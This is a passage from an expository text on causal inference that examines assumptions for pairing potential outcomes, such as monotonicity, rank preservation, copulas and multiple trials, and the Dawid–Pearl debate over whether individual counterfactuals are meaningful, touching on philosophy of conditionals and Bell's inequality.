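Average effects that differ between subgroups refute the assumption of a constant effect, and so does almost any effect on a yes-or-no outcome. A constant effect also requires outcomes in the two arms to have the same distribution, except that one is shifted. Van Buuren's two surgeries don't fit this pattern, because survival varies more after the new one. Whether an effect is constant also depends on the scale. If tutoring adds ten points to every score, it raises a score of 40 by 25% and a score of 80 by 12.5%, so the effect is constant in points but not in percentages.

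Passing the test on the two distributions doesn't confirm a constant effect, because the reversing model passes it perfectly. Better records can catch the reversing model. Suppose that pupils with good marks last year average 58 without tutoring. Under the reversing model they would average 52 with it, so tutoring would appear to harm them, whereas a constant effect predicts 68. But suppose last year's marks account for a part W of each pupil's score and leave a part V unexplained. Then this model survives the check:

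$$\text{score} = 50 + 10X + W + (1 - 2X)\,V$$

It reverses only V, the part of the score that the records don't predict. Each new measurement shrinks V and so reduces the possible error about one pupil, but the check never tests V itself.

### Monotonicity

Monotonicity is the assumption that a treatment makes nobody worse off (or, for a harmful exposure, that it makes nobody better off). It allows effects to vary, and for a yes-or-no outcome it fixes all four response types. Suppose again that 40% of patients survive without a drug and 60% survive with it:

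- Harmed: 0%, by assumption.
- Survives either way: 40%, because everyone who would survive without the drug would also survive with it.
- Helped: 60 − 40 = 20%, because the other treated survivors must owe their lives to the drug.
- Dies either way: the remaining 40%.

This is population A, where the probability of necessity for a treated survivor is 20/60, or one third. Without the assumption, one third was only the lowest possible value.

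As in the French job-counselling data, a negative average effect in any subgroup refutes monotonicity. Tian and Pearl add a stricter test for researchers who also have records of people who chose for themselves. If the drug harms nobody, then a population in which some people take it must do at least as well as if nobody did, and no better than if everybody did:

$$P(Y(0)=1) \;\le\; P(Y=1) \;\le\; P(Y(1)=1)$$

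Li and Pearl's imagined vaccine fails this test, because only 20% of people who chose for themselves whether to be vaccinated stayed well, compared with 48% of unvaccinated people in the trial. Either the vaccine harms some people or the trial and the records come from different populations. Tian and Pearl point out that researchers who are sure of monotonicity on theoretical grounds can use the test to check whether the two sources match.

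Tian and Pearl also prove that no better test of this kind exists, because any trial data and records that pass their test could have come from a monotone treatment. The same data could usually have come from a non-monotone treatment too. For example, the figures in the lawsuit over Mr. A pass the test for a drug that never prevents a death, but they also fit a drug that would have saved all 28 patients who died without it.

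### Rank preservation

When the outcome is a score or a number of years, monotonicity doesn't determine the missing outcome, but rank preservation does. Rank preservation is the assumption that a unit would hold the same rank among all units under either treatment. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, the pupil who scored 63 untutored is at about the 90th percentile. The 90th percentile of the tutored pupils is about 73, so under this assumption he would have scored about 73 with tutoring. The method doesn't require a constant effect, an explicit equation or equal spreads in the two arms. Wu and Wang describe a version that estimates the percentiles from a person's recorded characteristics. It needs the person's actual outcome, so it can't predict the effect on someone who hasn't yet been treated or observed.

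Applied to van Buuren's patients, it gives reasonable but imperfect answers. Matching the shortest survival after the new surgery with the shortest after the standard surgery, and so on upwards, gives the right answer for John, Peter, Torey and Ruth. Caren lived 0 years after the new surgery, and her estimated survival after the standard one is 4 years, but the true figure is 6. Joyce's estimate is 5 or 6 years, and the true figure is 4.

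Outcomes in the two arms alone can never refute rank preservation, because any two distributions can be matched rank by rank, but other recorded characteristics can. Suppose girls make up 60% of the top tenth of untutored pupils. Under rank preservation, the same pupils would be in the top tenth with tutoring, so girls must also make up about 60% of the top tenth in the tutored arm. If they make up only 45%, some pupils must have changed rank. A match would not show that nobody did, because girls could change places with other girls. Even the reversing model, which turns the ranking upside down, produces a match if girls and boys have the same distribution of U.

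The answer also depends on the group within which pupils are ranked. Suppose girls and boys score equally without tutoring, and tutoring adds ten points to every girl's score and nothing to any boy's. Each boy then keeps his rank among boys but falls in the overall ranking. For a boy who scored 63 untutored, assuming he keeps his rank among boys gives the correct tutored score of 63, while assuming he keeps his overall rank gives about 70. Researchers could detect this mistake from the trial data if they had recorded the pupils' sex, but not if the effect depended on a trait they had not measured.

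### Independence and stated correlations

Another approach is to assume how strongly the two potential outcomes are related. At one extreme, they are independent, so that knowing how a patient would fare without the drug tells us nothing about how they would fare with it. For survival rates of 40% and 60%, the share who survive either way is then 0.4 × 0.6 = 24%. More generally, if the correlation between the two outcomes is ρ,

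$$\text{survives either way} = p_1 p_0 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_0(1-p_0)} = 0.24 + 0.24\,\rho$$

One number therefore fixes all four response types.

| Assumption | Helped | Harmed | Probability that the drug was necessary for a treated survivor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% to 60% | 0% to 40% | 33% to 100% |
| Correlation is zero or positive | 20% to 36% | 0% to 16% | 33% to 60% |
| Independence (ρ = 0) | 36% | 16% | 60% |
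| Monotonicity (ρ = 0.67) | 20% | 0% | 33% |
| Population B (ρ = −0.58) | 50% | 30% | 83% |

Wu and Wang consider a positive correlation between a person's outcomes under the two treatments reasonable in many applications, since people healthy enough to do well under one treatment tend to do well under another. The assumption lowers the largest possible share of people harmed from 40% to 16%, but population B violates it.

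Any two overall survival rates are compatible with independence between a patient's two outcomes, but splitting the patients into groups can refute it. When half of them are frail and half robust, as in the earlier example, between 30% and 40% of all patients must survive either way, whereas independence predicts 24%. The correlation between the outcomes must therefore be between 0.25 and 0.67. A researcher can instead assume that the outcomes are independent within each group, which gives 28% helped and 8% harmed. Those figures fit the data, but so does every other figure in the range.

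For outcomes on a scale, a correlation alone isn't enough. Researchers also need a copula, which is a rule for pairing two distributions. The most familiar is the Gaussian copula, under which the two potential outcomes follow a joint bell curve with a chosen correlation. If tutored and untutored scores have averages of 60 and 50 and a standard deviation of 10, the choice has these consequences:

| Chosen correlation | Tutored score of the pupil who got 63 untutored | Pupils whom tutoring harms |
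|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73 exactly | 0% |
| 0.5 | 66.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 8.7 | 16% |
| 0 | 60 on average, with a standard deviation of 10 | 24% |
| −1 | 47 exactly | 31% |

The steady model is the top row and the reversing model the bottom row. The correlation is the r that Neyman could not estimate from his field trial, and a trial can't show which row is true, however many pupils it includes. Good predictors narrow the choice. If earlier test results explain three quarters of the variance in both arms, and predict the two scores in the same way, the correlation can't be below 0.5. The trial then rules out the bottom two rows but still can't distinguish the top two.

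### Ruling out some response types

Monotonicity works for a yes-or-no outcome by declaring one response type empty. Koch and Imai (2026), in *A General Framework for Identifying the Joint Potential Outcome Distribution*, worked out which exclusions of this sort are enough for any number of treatments and outcome levels. They build a table with a row and a column for each remaining response type. Each cell counts the treatments under which the two types would have the same outcome. A trial fixes the share of every type exactly when this table, read as a matrix, has an inverse. For the four types of a yes-or-no outcome, in the order dies either way, helped, survives either way, harmed, the matrix is

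$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The columns for the two "either way" types have the same sum as the columns for helped and harmed, so the matrix has no inverse. A trial would therefore give the same results if equal shares of patients moved from both types in one pair to both types in the other. Without the last row and column, the matrix has an inverse, and the shares are 40%, 20% and 40%, as before.

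With three outcome levels, monotonicity stops being enough. Suppose patients can die, survive with a disability or recover fully. Two different populations then look identical in a trial:

- The drug saves 10% of patients from death but leaves them disabled, and turns disability into full recovery for another 10%.
- The drug turns death into full recovery for 10% of patients, while another 10% are disabled either way.

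Without treatment, 10% of patients in each population die and 10% are disabled. With treatment, 10% are disabled and 10% recover. The drug harms nobody in either population, but it helps 20% of patients in one and 10% in the other. To choose between the two populations, researchers have to exclude another type of patient, for instance by assuming that the drug never improves anyone's outcome by more than one level. That assumption rules out the jump from death to full recovery and fixes the remaining shares.

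Koch and Imai also derive the strictest test that trial data allow for a set of exclusions. If the drug changes each patient's outcome by at most one level, for example, the percentage who would die untreated and the percentage who would recover with the drug can't add up to more than 100. If those figures are 60% and 50%, at least 10% of patients would die without the drug and recover with it, a jump of two levels. Passing the full test shows that at least one population without the excluded types fits the data. It doesn't show that the real population lacks those types, so that has to be assumed.

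### Allowing some exceptions

It is hard to be sure that a treatment harms no one, but researchers can make the weaker assumption that it harms at most a stated share of people. If a drug raises survival from 40% to 60% and harms at most 5% of patients, it helps between 20% and 25%.

Hashimoto, Kawakami and Tian (2026), in *Bounds and Identification of Joint Probabilities of Potential Outcomes and Observed Variables*, extended this idea to several treatments and outcome levels. A computer finds the lowest and highest values of the quantity in question across all the ways of pairing the outcomes that fit both the data and the assumptions. They applied the method to Project STAR, a trial from the late 1980s that randomly assigned pupils in 79 Tennessee schools to a regular class, a regular class with a teacher's aide, or a small class. Among the 5,967 pupils in their data, average third-grade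 scores were about 1,229 in regular classes, with or without an aide, and 1,244 in small classes.

They asked how many pupils would score in the bottom quarter in both kinds of regular class but above it in a small class.

| Assumption | Share of pupils |
|---|---|
| None | 0% to 26.1% |
| Adding an aide never lowers a pupil's score | 6.4% to 26.1% |
| A small class never gives a lower score than a regular class with an aide | 0% to 6.4% |
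| Each of these two steps may lower scores, but for no more than 5% of pupils | 1.4% to 11.4% |
| Neither step ever lowers a score or raises it by more than one quarter of the scale | 6.4% |

The table compares quarters of the score distribution, so "lower" means a lower quarter. The range of 1.4% to 11.4% is 6.4% plus or minus the 5% that the researchers chose to allow. Doubling the allowance would widen the range. The trial can't show which allowance is right, only when one is too small, because then the computer finds no pairing that fits. Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that 6.4% is a small share and might discourage schools from adopting small classes. That conclusion depends on one of the strict assumptions. It also leaves out pupils who would benefit from a small class in other ways, such as by moving from the third quarter to the top one.

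### Several trials

Instead of making an assumption about how the outcomes pair up in one trial, researchers can assume that they pair up in the same way in several. Wu and Mao (2025), in *The Promises of Multiple Experiments*, describe a treatment by two probabilities. Let a be the chance that a patient who would die untreated survives with the treatment, and b the chance that a patient who would survive untreated also survives with it. In each trial g,

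$$p_{1g} = a\,(1 - p_{0g}) + b\,p_{0g}$$

where p₀ and p₁ are the survival rates in the two arms. One trial gives one equation with two unknowns. If a and b are the same everywhere, a trial with a different untreated survival rate provides another equation.

Suppose survival rises from 40% to 60% in one hospital and from 70% to 75% in another. Then

$$0.60 = 0.6a + 0.4b, \qquad 0.75 = 0.3a + 0.7b$$

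which gives a = 0.4 and b = 0.9. In the first hospital, the drug saves 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of patients and kills 0.4 × 0.1 = 4%. The untreated survival rates must differ, because otherwise the equations are copies of each other, so cutting one trial randomly in half wouldn't work. If they differ only slightly, the answer is very imprecise. Even in Wu and Mao's simulations with ten trials of 500 patients, whose untreated survival rates ran from 50% to 80%, the estimate of a had a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points.

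The untestable premise is that a and b are the same in every trial. It can fail if hospitals give the drug differently, if patients take it less reliably in some places, or if patients differ in ways that matter beyond whether they would survive untreated. For example, patients who would die without the drug may be close to recovery in one hospital and beyond help in another.

Three or more trials allow a partial check, because the same a and b must fit all of them. If untreated survival in a third hospital is 20%, treated survival should be 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 50%. A result of 65% in a large trial would refute the premise, but a result of 50% would not confirm it. A drug that harms nobody would also fit all three hospitals if, among patients who would otherwise die, it saved a third in the first hospital, a sixth in the second and three eighths in the third. Wu and Mao say that passing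 the test shows only a lack of evidence against the premise.

### Did mailings stop anyone from voting?

Shahn and Madigan (2025), in *Identification and Estimation of Joint Potential Outcome Distributions from a Single Study*, point out that subgroups of one trial can serve as separate trials. The subgroups must differ in how often the outcome occurs without the treatment. Among people who would have the same untreated outcome, the treated outcome must not depend on the subgroup.

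They tried this on a field experiment that Gerber, Green and Larimer published in 2008. The experimenters randomly assigned households to receive letters urging them to vote in a 2006 primary election, or nothing, and then checked who voted. The letters raised turnout on average. Shahn and Madigan wanted to know whether the letters also discouraged some people from voting.

They first split the voters by sex, by age, and by whether they had voted in earlier elections. Each split gave an estimate above 100% for the share of would-be voters who still voted after getting a letter. Suppose letters raise turnout from 20% to 24% in one group and from 40% to 46% in another. A straight line through those points gives 112% turnout with letters in a group where everyone would vote anyway. An estimate above 100% is evidence that the premise is false for that split.

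They then divided people into four groups by sex and age, and adjusted for how likely each person was to vote, based on past voting, household size and local turnout. They now estimated that 100% of would-be voters still voted after getting a letter, and that the letters got 5.4% of would-be non-voters to vote.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The adjusted model used a curve that can't go above 100%, so an estimate of exactly 100% may reflect the same failure that earlier produced impossible figures. An estimate at that limit also makes the usual confidence intervals invalid, and Shahn and Madigan report none. They note that the two estimates fit the trial's overall turnout, but so do many other pairs, including some in which letters deter a few voters and persuade more non-voters.

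Shahn and Madigan also doubt that the premise is ever exactly true outside unusual cases. Suppose that people vote if they have the habit, the time and a reason to care, that older people are more likely to have the habit, and that letters give people a reason to care. An older person who would not vote without a letter probably has the habit but lacks the time or a reason to care. A younger one may lack the habit, which a letter can't supply. So letters will work differently on older and younger non-voters, although the premise requires them to work equally well. Shahn and Madigan expect most violations to be small and recommend recalculating the results for violations of various sizes. The researcher again chooses how large a violation to allow.

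### The same text from a changed model

Language models raise the same problem when researchers ask what a particular text would have said if the model had been altered before writing it. A model gives each possible next word a score, which determines the word's probability. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, add random noise from the Gumbel distribution to every score and pick the word with the highest total, which reproduces the probabilities exactly. They infer which noise could have produced the original text and run the altered model with that noise, a technique that *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019) had used outside language modelling and that *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies to student writing. But the probabilities don't determine which original text is paired with which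 altered one. Suppose a model gives the words "red", "green" and "blue" a chance of one third each, and an alteration raises "red" to a half and lowers the others to a quarter. With Gumbel noise, a text that said "blue" either keeps it or switches to "red". Another method divides the range from 0 to 1 into stretches, one for each word and as long as its probability, and picks the word whose stretch contains a random number. If the stretches follow the order above, a quarter of the texts that said "blue" switch to "green", although "green" has become less likely. Both methods reproduce the model's probabilities exactly, before and after the alteration. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that other choices are possible and defend theirs mainly by precedent, since psychologists and economists have long modelled human choices in a similar way.

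## Is there a fact about what would have happened?

Two models can fit every trial and still imply different answers about whether tutoring would have helped a particular pupil. Perhaps one of them is right and nobody can find out which, but the statistician Philip Dawid suspects that the question is badly posed. In *Causal inference without counterfactuals* (2000), he argues that counterfactuals are unnecessary for predicting the effects of a treatment, and that using them can mislead.

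### Untestable pairings and fixed fates

Dawid's first objection is that nobody can check the joint distribution of Y(1) and Y(0), although conclusions can depend on it. Suppose half of all headaches last one hour and the other half last four, whether people take aspirin or a chalk tablet. Aspirin may make no difference to any headache, or it may make every short headache long and every long one short.

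| | No headache changes | Short and long headaches swap |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference (aspirin minus chalk) | 0 hours | 0 hours |
| Average ratio (aspirin divided by chalk) | 1 | 2.125 |

In the right-hand column, half the ratios of aspirin to chalk are 4 and half are ¼. They average 2.125, so headaches seem to last more than twice as long with aspirin. But the ratios of chalk to aspirin also average 2.125, so headaches seem to last more than twice as long with chalk too. *Causal Inference Isn't What You Think It Is* (Dawid, 2020) uses the ratio to show that the average difference is a special case, because it happens not to depend on how the outcomes are paired.

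Dawid appeals to what he calls Jeffreys's law, the principle that two models should lead to the same conclusions if no observation could tell them apart. Liu (2008), in *A Review of Causal Inference*, illustrates the problem with three analysts who agree about the averages and the spread of outcomes in both arms of a trial, but disagree about how a unit's two potential outcomes are related, which no trial could reveal. The first thinks the two outcomes are unrelated, the second thinks they always differ by the same amount, and the third takes a view halfway between. For test scores with a standard deviation of 10 points, they would put the standard deviation of the individual effects at 14, 0 and 10 points respectively.

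Dawid also objects to what he calls fatalism. The potential-outcomes model treats a unit's responses, in a phrase that Liu quotes, as "predetermined attributes of unit u, waiting only to be uncovered". John, one of van Buuren's invented patients, lived 14 years after the new surgery. Taken literally, the model implies that this number existed before the operation, although his later infections, accidents and changes of diet had not yet happened. Dawid sees no way to test whether such a number exists.

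### One headache and two predictions

Dawid's alternative needs only the marginal distributions. Dawid (2014), in *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective*, imagines having a headache and wondering whether to take aspirin. Let P₁ be his prediction of how long the headache will last if he takes it, in the form of a probability distribution, and P₀ his prediction if he doesn't. Let L(y) measure how much he minds a headache of length y. He should take the aspirin if

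$$E_{P_1}[L(Y)] < E_{P_0}[L(Y)]$$

Someone deciding whether to take aspirin for a headache can learn P₁, the distribution of the headache's length if he takes it, from the aspirin group in a trial, and P₀, the distribution if he doesn't, from the control group, provided he regards himself as similar to the people in the trial. Holland uses two variables, Y(1) and Y(0), and one of them is always missing. Dawid uses a single variable, the length of the headache, and makes two predictions about it, so nothing is missing. He therefore asks in his slides whether the fundamental problem is one of causal inference or "just of this approach" to it.

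Dawid (2024), in *Potential outcomes and decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, compares potential outcomes with a problem in ordinary statistics. A statistician who is unsure whether the average height in a town is 170 or 175 centimetres considers two possible distributions of height. She doesn't give each person two heights, one per hypothesis, and consider how they correlate. Dawid sees as little reason to pair each unit's outcomes under two treatments, and calls the individual effect "not merely unnecessary but metaphysical".

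Dawid concedes that counterfactuals seem necessary for questions about the cause of an effect, such as "My headache has gone. Is it because I took aspirin?" Questions about the effects of a cause, such as "Will aspirin help my headache?", need only two predictions, one with aspirin and one without. He adds that the answer to a question about the cause of an effect may stay ambiguous even with unlimited data. Suppose a tutored pupil scored 73 in a trial where the averages were 60 with tutoring and 50 without, and the spreads were equal. If the pairs of scores follow a joint bell curve with correlation ρ, the expected effect on this pupil is 23 − 13ρ points. If we assume only that ρ isn't negative, the expected effect could be anywhere from 10 to 23 points. Dawid advises recording more about each pupil, which narrows the range.

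Pearl (2022), in *Causation and decision*, argues that a ban on counterfactual expressions excludes too much, including the probability of necessity and much of the study of mechanisms. Shpitser (2022), in a comment on Dawid's framework, doubts that causal inference is only an aid to decisions, because researchers run many studies to establish a scientific relationship, with no particular decision in mind.

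### Pearl's defence of fixed responses

Whether it is fatalistic to assume that each unit has a fixed response depends on what a unit is. Pearl (2000), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, agrees that it sounds "horridly fatalistic" to say that a named person must respond in one particular way. But he takes the unit to be all the conditions that might affect the response, including those that arise after the treatment. John's background factors would then include every infection he was going to catch. On this definition, a fixed response is no stranger than the determinism of the physicist Pierre-Simon Laplace, in which the laws of nature settle what happens and randomness reflects our ignorance of the conditions.

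Once all those conditions are fixed, a patient belongs to one of the four response types, so the frequency of each set of conditions determines the frequency of each type. Pearl can therefore derive the joint distribution of potential outcomes from a model of how outcomes arise, instead of postulating it. Some parts of such a model are testable. For instance, comparing trial results with records of people who chose their own treatment can refute monotonicity.

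Pearl also argues that ordinary science is full of counterfactuals. By Ohm's law, a resistor that carries 1 ampere at 6 volts would have carried 2 amperes at 12 volts. Nobody can apply both voltages at the same moment, yet nobody calls the law metaphysical. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a physicist can test the same resistor at hundreds of voltages and find that it always behaves the same way. This is Holland's scientific solution, and it isn't available for a patient who dies, because that patient can't be treated again.

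Pearl's most ambitious argument is that resting a conclusion on an untestable assumption does no harm if the conclusion has no practical consequences. If it does have them, he argues, we can test the assumption by seeing whether decisions based on it turn out well. I don't think such a test is always possible. A court that blames the treatment for Joe's death may order the manufacturer to pay his family, but nothing that happens afterwards could reveal that the verdict was wrong. For the aspirin question, Pearl proposes checking whether people whom aspirin seemed to help once are more likely than others to benefit next time. The result would be useful, but it would not show whether aspirin cured the earlier headache.

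A structural causal model holds the background factors, and only those, the same across what Dawid (2022) calls "parallel universes". In *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, he complains that nobody justifies this choice. Wang and colleagues say that the player who called heads and missed out on the 10,000-dollar prize would have won by calling tails, which is true if the coin would have landed the same way. But the player called before the toss, and a different word might have changed the thrower's timing by a few milliseconds, and so how the coin landed. The modeller decides whether to hold the toss fixed, and the answer depends on that decision.

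### A chance of each outcome

There is a position between Pearl's and Dawid's. Each unit may have a probability of each outcome under each treatment, without any fixed outcome. James Robins and Sander Greenland analysed the probability of causation on this assumption in 1989. The individual effect becomes a difference between two chances:

$$\text{individual effect} = p_i(1) - p_i(0)$$

Lin (2024), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals and the Epistemology of Causal Inference*, uses cards to compare two models. In the usual model, each patient has one face-down card per treatment, marked "cured" or "not cured". In the new model, the patient has a shuffled deck per treatment, and taking a treatment means drawing a card from its deck. If each deck has only one card, the new model is the same as the usual one.

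Suppose the player had turned down the offer and nobody had tossed the coin. If the coin had a fixed potential outcome, then it would have landed heads or it would have landed tails if tossed, and we don't know which. If it had only a chance, then it would have had a 50% chance of landing heads, and there is no further fact about how it would have landed.

The same change adds a third model to Pearl's two for the trial in which Joe died:

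| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Chance model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each patient has | the same outcome either way | opposite outcomes | a 50% chance of surviving either way |
| Treated patients who survive | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Untreated patients who survive | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Without the treatment, Joe | would have died | would have lived | would have had a 50% chance of living |

In the chance model, the individual effect is zero for everyone, as in model 1, but it is no longer true that Joe would have died anyway.

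If patients have chances of survival rather than fixed outcomes, a drug that raises the survival rate from 40% to 60% could raise every patient's chance by 20 percentage points. Fixed outcomes rule this out. The trial can't distinguish this population from populations A and B, so allowing chances adds to the models that fit the data.

The question matters most for the woman who has tested paracetamol on thousands of her own headaches. If each headache has a fixed outcome with the tablet and a fixed outcome without it, her records put the probability that yesterday's headache would have lasted over two hours without the tablet between 17% and 86%. If instead all her headaches have the same chances and each outcome is random, the probability is 51%, the share of her headaches that outlast two hours on a placebo. Her records can't show which view is right because, as Dawid points out, any pair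 of outcome distributions, one with treatment and one without, can come from many models in which the treatment and some unseen quantity fully determine the outcome.

### Stalnaker and Lewis

Philosophers had much the same argument decades earlier, about grammar and logic. The principle at stake, conditional excluded middle, covers every pair of statements A and B:

> Either B would be the case if A were, or B would not be the case if A were.

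Robert Stalnaker accepted this in 1968 and David Lewis rejected it in 1973. Both judge a counterfactual by the possible situations where A is true that are otherwise most like the actual one. Stalnaker assumes there is always a single most similar situation, and Lewis does not. *Conditionals Based on Selection Functions, Modal Operators and Probabilities* (2025) describes Stalnaker's conditional as Lewis's with a uniqueness requirement added.

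If nobody tossed a coin, a toss that lands heads and a toss that lands tails seem equally close to what actually happened. For Lewis, "it would have landed heads" is then false, because the coin lands tails in some of the closest situations, and "it would have landed tails" is false for the same reason. Lin reconstructs the argument from chance as follows. If someone had tossed the coin, there would have been a positive chance of tails, so it could have landed tails. But it sounds absurd to say that it would have landed heads and could have landed tails, so we have to give up "would have landed heads".

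Stalnaker replied in 1981 that one can accept these chances and keep the principle. On his account, a counterfactual always picks out one situation, but our language may leave open which one. A statement is true if it holds for every choice of situation, and false if it holds for none. "It would have landed heads" holds for some choices but not others, so it is neither true nor false. "It would have landed heads or it would have landed tails" holds for every choice, so it is true.

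Anyone who writes Y(0) as a single number, 0 or 1, for a treated patient has sided with Stalnaker, usually without noticing. Lin observes that Dawid's objection closely resembles Lewis's, though Dawid seems not to have known this. Pearl's equations also fit Stalnaker's view, since they give one outcome once the background factors are fixed. Stalnaker's principle can still fail for a set of candidates, as *Team semantics for interventionist counterfactuals and causal dependence* (2017) shows. If some patients with Joe's record would have lived without the treatment and others would have died, neither "they would have lived" nor "they would have died" is true of the whole set.

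### Keeping to one world at a time

Some researchers keep potential outcomes but avoid any claim that relates outcomes under different treatments. Thomas Richardson and James Robins introduced single-world intervention graphs for this purpose in 2013. *Potential outcome and decision theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (Richardson and Robins, 2023) describes how to draw one by splitting the treatment in an ordinary causal diagram into two halves. One half keeps the incoming arrows and represents the treatment the unit would naturally get, such as the one a doctor would choose. The other half keeps the outgoing arrows and represents the value an experimenter imposes. Every variable downstream of the treatment becomes a potential outcome under that value.

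The graph for "drug" contains the doctor's choice and Y(1), and the graph for "no drug" contains the doctor's choice and Y(0). No graph contains both outcomes, so no graph implies anything about how they are paired. A researcher may still claim that the doctor's choice is unrelated to Y(1), but an experiment in which each choice is recorded and everyone is then given the drug could refute that claim.

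Users of Pearl's models commonly assume more, namely that the hidden factors behind different variables are independent. Richardson and Robins object that this assumption is untestable and that it identifies quantities which no randomized experiment on the recorded variables could. Consider the drug that acts partly by changing blood pressure, and suppose that separate coin tosses decide whether a patient's pressure would be high or low with the drug and without it. Imagine two populations that fare alike without the drug:

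- In the first, another toss decides which patients survive on the drug.
- In the second, patients on the drug survive exactly when their blood pressure is what it would have been without the drug.

In both populations, half of the treated patients survive, whether their blood pressure varies naturally or an experimenter fixes it at either level. But if patients could take the drug and keep the blood pressure they would have had without it, half would survive in the first population and all would survive in the second. Assuming that the hidden factors are independent rules out the second population, but no trial of the drug and blood pressure gives a reason to make that assumption.

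Dawid regards his own theory as essentially equivalent to this one, with only small differences. He still sees no use for the extra variables, because the link between them is unknowable and irrelevant to questions about interventions.

Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *Causal modelling without introducing counterfactuals or abstract distributions*, go further. They treat causal inference as predicting outcomes in finite populations under each treatment, without assuming that counterfactual outcomes are well defined or making any untestable assumptions. A hospital might predict how many of next year's 500 patients will survive on the drug, then give it to them and count the survivors. If the prediction is far off, the hospital can look for the source of the error. Joe's question isn't a prediction of this kind, so their approach doesn't address it.

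### Counterfactual premises as scaffolding

Pearl thinks these restrictions confuse two kinds of empiricism. In his terms, a dogmatic empiricist requires both the questions and every symbol used to answer them to be testable. A pragmatic empiricist requires only that the questions be testable and may use any theory to answer them, much as mathematicians use imaginary numbers to reach results about ordinary ones. Pearl adds that the main results of the preceding two decades of causal inference could have come from work without counterfactuals, but didn't. Dawid answered, according to Liu, that he hadn't yet seen the advantage of using counterfactuals.

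A method from economics, part of the work behind the 2021 Nobel Prize, makes a good test. Suppose a lottery decides who gets an offer of treatment, and people then do as they like:

| | Take the treatment | Are cured |
|---|---|---|
| Offered | 70% | 50% |
| Not offered | 10% | 38% |

The standard argument assumes that each person either would or would not take the treatment if offered, and likewise if not offered. It also assumes that nobody does the opposite of what the lottery suggests, and that an offer affects health only through the treatment. Then 10% of people always take it, 30% never do, and the remaining 60%, the compliers, take it only if offered. The offer changes nothing for the first two groups, so the compliers account for the whole gain of 12 points, and the treatment's average effect on them is

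$$\frac{0.50 - 0.38}{0.70 - 0.10} = 0.20$$

Every number in the fraction is an observed proportion, but the argument sorts people by what they would have done, and it relies on conditional excluded middle to ensure that the groups include everyone. Lin presents, then argues against, the case for believing the principle because our best theory of causal inference can't do without it.

Lin then shows that it can. Lin's model gives each person one chance of taking the treatment with an offer and another without one, and assumes that an offer never lowers the chance. The same fraction, 0.20, is then an average of individual effects, weighted by how much the offer raises each person's chance of taking the treatment. Economists could keep their calculations and change only the description of the result. The replacement has its own drawback, because the model allows only a person's identity to influence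 both whether they take the treatment and whether they recover. A bad day that makes someone skip the tablets and also slows their recovery would violate this assumption.

The counterfactual premise was convenient in this example, but a different step leads to the same number. Such a premise does less harm than one that changes the answer, as the independence assumption does in the blood-pressure example.

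### Bell's inequality

In physics, an experiment has contradicted an assumption about unmeasured outcomes. The physicist John Bell found the argument behind the test in 1964, and John Clauser and three colleagues gave it the form below in 1969.

A source sends the two particles of each pair to two distant laboratories. The first laboratory makes one of two measurements on its particle, chosen at random, and the second does the same with its own two. Every result is +1 or −1. Each particle undergoes only one measurement, so the other result is missing, exactly as in Holland's problem. Assume that the missing results are nevertheless definite, and write A₀ and A₁ for the first particle's two results and B₀ and B₁ for the second's. Assume locality too, meaning that neither particle's results depend on which measurement the other laboratory makes. Then for every pair,

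$$S = A_0B_0 + A_0B_1 + A_1B_0 - A_1B_1 = A_0(B_0 + B_1) + A_1(B_0 - B_1) = \pm 2$$

because one of the brackets is always 0 and the other is 2 or −2. Nobody can observe S for a single pair. But the average of S is the sum of four averages, and the random choices give a fair sample for each one, in the way that a lottery recovers an average effect. So the measured total should lie between −2 and 2, apart from sampling error.

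Quantum mechanics predicts totals of up to 2√2, about 2.83, and experiments have repeatedly found totals above 2. In 2015 a team in Delft, using electrons 1.3 kilometres apart, measured 2.42 with a standard error of 0.20. Experiments with light that year gave far stronger statistical evidence against a closely related limit.

At least one assumption must therefore be false, and the experiments don't show which. Some physicists give up definite unmeasured results. Others keep them and give up locality, as in David Bohm's theory. A third option, which few find attractive, is to deny that the choice of measurement is independent of the particles' hidden properties. Replacing definite results with chances isn't enough. If each particle's chances depend only on its own measurement and on the pair's shared past, and the two results are otherwise independent, the limit is still 2. The experiments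 therefore don't favour the chance view over Pearl's. Pearl says that only quantum phenomena show associations that might conflict with Laplace's picture.

A medical trial of one treatment cannot produce a conflict like this. The laboratories in Bell's experiment measure four results in four overlapping pairs, and no joint distribution of all four results reproduces the measurements. A two-arm trial measures Y(1) in some patients and Y(0) in others, never both in the same patient. Any two marginal distributions fit some joint distribution, such as the one in which the outcomes are independent. So whatever share of patients survived in each arm of Joe's trial, the results would have been compatible with his having had two definite outcomes.

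## Do decisions need answers about individuals?

Nobody can observe whether Joe would have lived without the treatment, but a doctor still has to decide what to give the next patient with his disease. If the doctor and the patient care only about the outcome that occurs, a trial gives them all the information they need about effects. The trial is not enough if they also care how the outcome came about, for instance if they think a death the drug causes is worse than one it fails to prevent.

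### When only the outcome counts

Let u(d, y) be the value of getting treatment d and then having outcome y. This value can take account of costs and side effects as well as survival. The expected value of a treatment, and the difference between treating and not treating, are

$$V(d) = E[u(d, Y(d))] = \sum_y u(d,y)\,P(Y(d)=y)$$

$$V(1) - V(0) = \sum_y u(1,y)\,P(Y(1)=y) \;-\; \sum_y u(0,y)\,P(Y(0)=y)$$

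Each sum contains only one marginal distribution, and each arm of a trial estimates one of these distributions. How the two outcomes pair up within a patient does not affect the sums.

If survival counts 1 and death counts 0, the difference is p₁ − p₀, the average effect. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, extend the argument to a large group of patients. Let patient i belong to a subgroup with survival rates pᵢ with the treatment and qᵢ without it. If doctors treat only the patients in a set S, the expected number of survivors is

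$$\sum_{\text{all}} q_i + \sum_{i \in S} (p_i - q_i)$$

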